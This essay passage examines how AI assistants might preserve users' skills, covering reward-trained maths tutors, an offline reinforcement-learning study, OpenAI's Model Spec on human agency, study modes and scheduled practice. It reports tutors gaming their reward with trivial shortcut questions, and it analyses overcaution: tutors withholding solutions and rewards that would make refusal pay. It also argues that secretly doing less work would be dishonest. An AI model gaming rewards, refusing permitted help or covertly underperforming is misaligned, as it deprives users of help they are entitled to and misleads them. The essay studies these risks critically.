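Leaving decisions to people may not be enough to preserve their skills. Empower divides the work according to what a model can predict, which may have little to do with what the person needs to practise. Loop syntax is among the most predictable code, so a beginner learning loops would have them written for her. An expert who has written thousands of loops loses little by this and still makes the design choices, so the method probably suits experts better.

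Even an expert could lose important practice. When the billing programmer traces a fault, the difficult part is finding the wrong line. If a model can predict the corrected line from the surrounding code, Empower may write it before she has understood the problem. Better models will predict more of her work, so Empower will leave her less to do at the same threshold. The house-building assistant had the same weakness, because it left work to people only while it was unsure what they wanted.

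### Tutors that earn reward from a student's success

Another approach is to reward the model for what a person can do after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used this approach to train a mathematics tutor on conversations with a simulated student. Both were small language models. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had taught well or had simply handed over the solution. The tutor's reward was:

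reward = share of the student's answers that are correct − λ (only if a judge rejects the conversation)

The penalty λ sets how much teaching matters relative to correct answers. Suppose the student always succeeds after the tutor gives the solution, and succeeds half the time after hints. With λ = 0, the tutor earns 1 for the solution and 0.5 for hints, so it learns to give solutions. With λ = 0.75, the solution earns 0.25, so hints are the better choice.

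The results on 500 new problems followed this pattern.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, in points | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judges' approval alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

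A moderate penalty removed most of the leaked solutions but lowered success by about five points. Tutors with a low penalty used shortcuts, such as posing a question like "2+3=?" when that sum was the only step left in the problem.

A reward for teaching style can instead make a tutor withhold too much help. The tutor rewarded only for the judges' approval rarely revealed solutions, and it helped the student less than the untrained model did. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM also fails students who need more direct help because it is so reluctant to reveal solutions.

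However, their measure of success is weak evidence of lasting skill. The student model retried the same problem with the whole conversation still in its context. Its parameters never changed, so it was no more capable on the next problem than before the lesson. The tutor learned to write conversations from which a reader can work out the answer. Such conversations may help a child understand an explanation, but the child also has to remember the method and use it on a new problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students.

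### Learning from people's later answers

An earlier paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), used real people's unaided answers as part of the reward. Participants were asked to choose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. On each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button for requesting the recommendation.

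They first collected answers from 142 people who received these kinds of help largely at random. An algorithm then learned which kind to give in which situation, using this reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without AI

Each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0, only the present decision counts, and with λ = 1, only what the person has learned counts.

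Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the trained systems. Those trained for accuracy reliably improved people's decisions. In the first experiment, people who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking learned significantly more from the system trained for learning than from the one trained for accuracy. Other participants did not, and the second experiment found no significant difference in learning between the two systems. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the limited effect on learning partly to a weak signal and partly to the four kinds of help available, none of which reliably improves learning.

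The data collection produced a weak signal. The 142 people answered 3,408 questions during the assisted part of the study but only 852 unaided questions afterwards, so each unaided answer had to represent the effect of four earlier questions. Judging from the pay, the whole session lasted only about 11 minutes, so the reward reflected what people could do a few minutes later, which is much easier to measure than what they can do the following month.

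### Why unaided performance is a difficult reward

Testing users a month later would make the data more relevant but far more expensive to collect. Suppose 60% of one assistant version's users can solve a test problem after a month, compared with 65% for another version. If each user attempts one problem, a developer needs about 1,500 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and training involves comparing many versions. A month of use also contains hundreds of replies, so it would be hard to tell which ones helped or harmed.

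Training on simulated learners avoids the delay, but the assistant then learns to teach the simulation rather than real people. Buçinca and colleagues used real data because they expected any assumptions they built into a simulated person to be wrong. Developers could train the assistant on simulated learners and regularly check how well real learners perform without help weeks after using it. If simulated learners' scores kept rising while real learners' scores stayed flat, developers would know that the simulation had stopped being useful.

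A reward for unaided performance can also teach an assistant to refuse. In several of the trials with real learners, people who practised alone did about as well as people who practised with the best-designed AI. An assistant rewarded only for later unaided scores could therefore earn almost the full reward by doing nothing. Subtracting a baseline would help:

reward for teaching = later unaided score with the assistant − later unaided score after practice alone

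Refusal now earns zero, and the assistant earns more only if people learn more with it than by practising alone. The developer would still need to add some reward for finished work, since most people who open a coding assistant have work to finish. How to weight the two rewards is a judgement about what people should want from the assistant, which data can't settle.

### Written rules on human agency

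Developers also make such judgements in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could equally describe a programmer who can trace a fault alone or one who can build more than ever as long as GPT is running.

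Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages that bear most directly on reliance. The Spec criticizes models that optimize for immediate approval, and warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". But it allows GPT to point out consequences the user may have overlooked. In one example, a user realizes after some thought that the harder option fits what they care about most. GPT may help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

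Suppose the billing programmer asks for the tenth rounding fix of the month. Under these passages, GPT could reasonably mention how often she has asked and offer to go through this one with her. If she still wants the fix, GPT should write it.

This is an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Most of the Spec's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Reliance is one of the difficult cases, because each request is harmless by itself and the harm comes only as requests accumulate.

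Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Spec's principles and rules of action. The difference could affect how much users rely on a model. A rule such as "give students hints first" is easy to check, but it will fail when a student already understands the method and only wants to confirm an answer. A model that relies on judgement could handle that student better, but outsiders would find it harder to predict what it will do or to tell when it has judged wrongly. To find out which approach better preserves skill, researchers would have to test what users can do alone after months with each model.

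Study modes are a more concrete attempt to support learning. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasize guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. This describes how the products are supposed to work and doesn't show how they affect learning. The nearest comparison is the Turkish tutor that withheld solutions, which prevented a loss in learning but didn't improve it.

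*Designing Against Deskilling* also cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. Giving hints gradually can fail too, because students can keep asking until they get the answer. Those who did this with older tutoring software tended to learn less. A study mode that gives another step whenever a student claims to be stuck encourages the same behaviour.

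### Who should decide

A programmer who asks for working code has a strong claim to get it. She knows her deadline, her other duties and whether she plans to be a programmer in five years, while the assistant sees only her request and perhaps some past conversations. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position as having the model warn people that they are making a mistake and then let them make it. OpenAI gave some of its reasoning in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), writing that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

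It would be dishonest for an assistant to secretly write less than it could so that a programmer gets some practice, because this would mislead her about what it can do. She might blame herself or switch to a competitor. If the assistant tells her that it is giving a hint and that the full answer is available, she can disagree with that choice.

The case for overriding a user's present wishes is that she may have chosen several hundred times to save ten minutes without ever choosing to lose the ability to trace a fault, or even noticing that she had lost it. But a model that acts on its own prediction that she will regret this can be wrong about her, and it may make the same mistake with millions of people.

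A user's earlier instructions are much better evidence of what she wants than a forecast is. Suppose she told the assistant in January that she wanted to stay able to trace faults without it. If it reminds her in June and offers a hint, it is carrying out her decision. If she asks for the full answer anyway, the assistant should probably follow her latest request, because an invoice run that has failed at midnight is a good reason to postpone practice. Reminding her takes a few seconds, but refusing to help could cost her employer a day's billing.

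Her employer also has a stake in how the assistant helps her, and the Spec gives it considerable power. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what developers allow. A billing company that builds its own assistant on GPT could make it give hints on every fault, or make it write every fix at once. This order of authority determines whose instructions the model follows, but it doesn't ensure that the company gives proper weight to the programmer's skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, a manager who expects to leave soon gives it too little. In other cases it is the employer that has good reason to insist on practice, because it pays when nobody can fix an outage.

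The public also has an interest when mistakes harm people outside the firm. Patients and airline passengers cannot inspect the skills of the person who checks the machine, and neither that person nor her employer suffers all the harm an error causes. This is a good reason to require certain workers to show that they can still do the task unaided, but it gives little reason to make every chatbot teach, since nobody else suffers if a tourist forgets how to plan a holiday. It is also a reason not to leave the matter to the model. If OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the public good on their own initiative, then legislators, professional bodies and employers have to put the requirement in writing, and people who object can challenge them.

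Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec requires GPT to support human oversight and make its actions legible. This makes checking easier for people who have the skill to do it, but it does not maintain that skill.

### Modes, defaults and scheduled practice

An optional learning mode respects users' wishes and works well for people who already know they want to learn. But they have to remember to switch it on, usually when a quick answer is most attractive. People who have not noticed their skills slipping have no reason to look for the setting.

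Defaults affect people who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, these people seldom asked for the AI's recommendation when they had to request it. One extra click was apparently enough to leave them working on their own, although they may also have gone without help they needed. *Designing Against Deskilling* recommends that designers keep complete answers available but make requesting them more deliberate. This seems a fair compromise for a student, but an extra step on every request would soon annoy a professional who already knows what she wants to delegate. The default should therefore depend on the task and on what the user has said about it.

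The Spec already provides some of what this requires. Its new guidance covers how GPT should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, without overgeneralizing from them or overriding the details of a request. An assistant could ask the billing programmer once which parts of her job she wants to remain able to do alone. It could then write her date-formatting code without comment, offer a hint before a fix when she asks about a fault, and check her preferences again after a few months. She might choose badly at first, but she could change her answer later.

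Scheduled practice separates learning from production. The assistant does the ordinary work at full speed, and at a fixed time each week the programmer works without the assistant to trace a fault planted in a copy of the system. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour job, a known amount of time that the company can plan for. The assistant does not have to guess when to teach, and no customer waits while the programmer learns. The exercise needs to resemble real faults closely enough for the skill to carry over, and it will be among the first things a busy manager cancels.

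These sessions would also supply the data that developers lack. A company with 200 programmers would collect about 10,000 unaided attempts a year, and it could link each one to how that person had used the assistant in the preceding weeks. If the company also randomized the assistant's settings, the developer could learn which kinds of help leave people more capable and train on the results. The programmers would have to trust the company not to use their scores to decide pay or dismissals. Otherwise, they would have a strong reason to practise for the test or secretly use an assistant during it.
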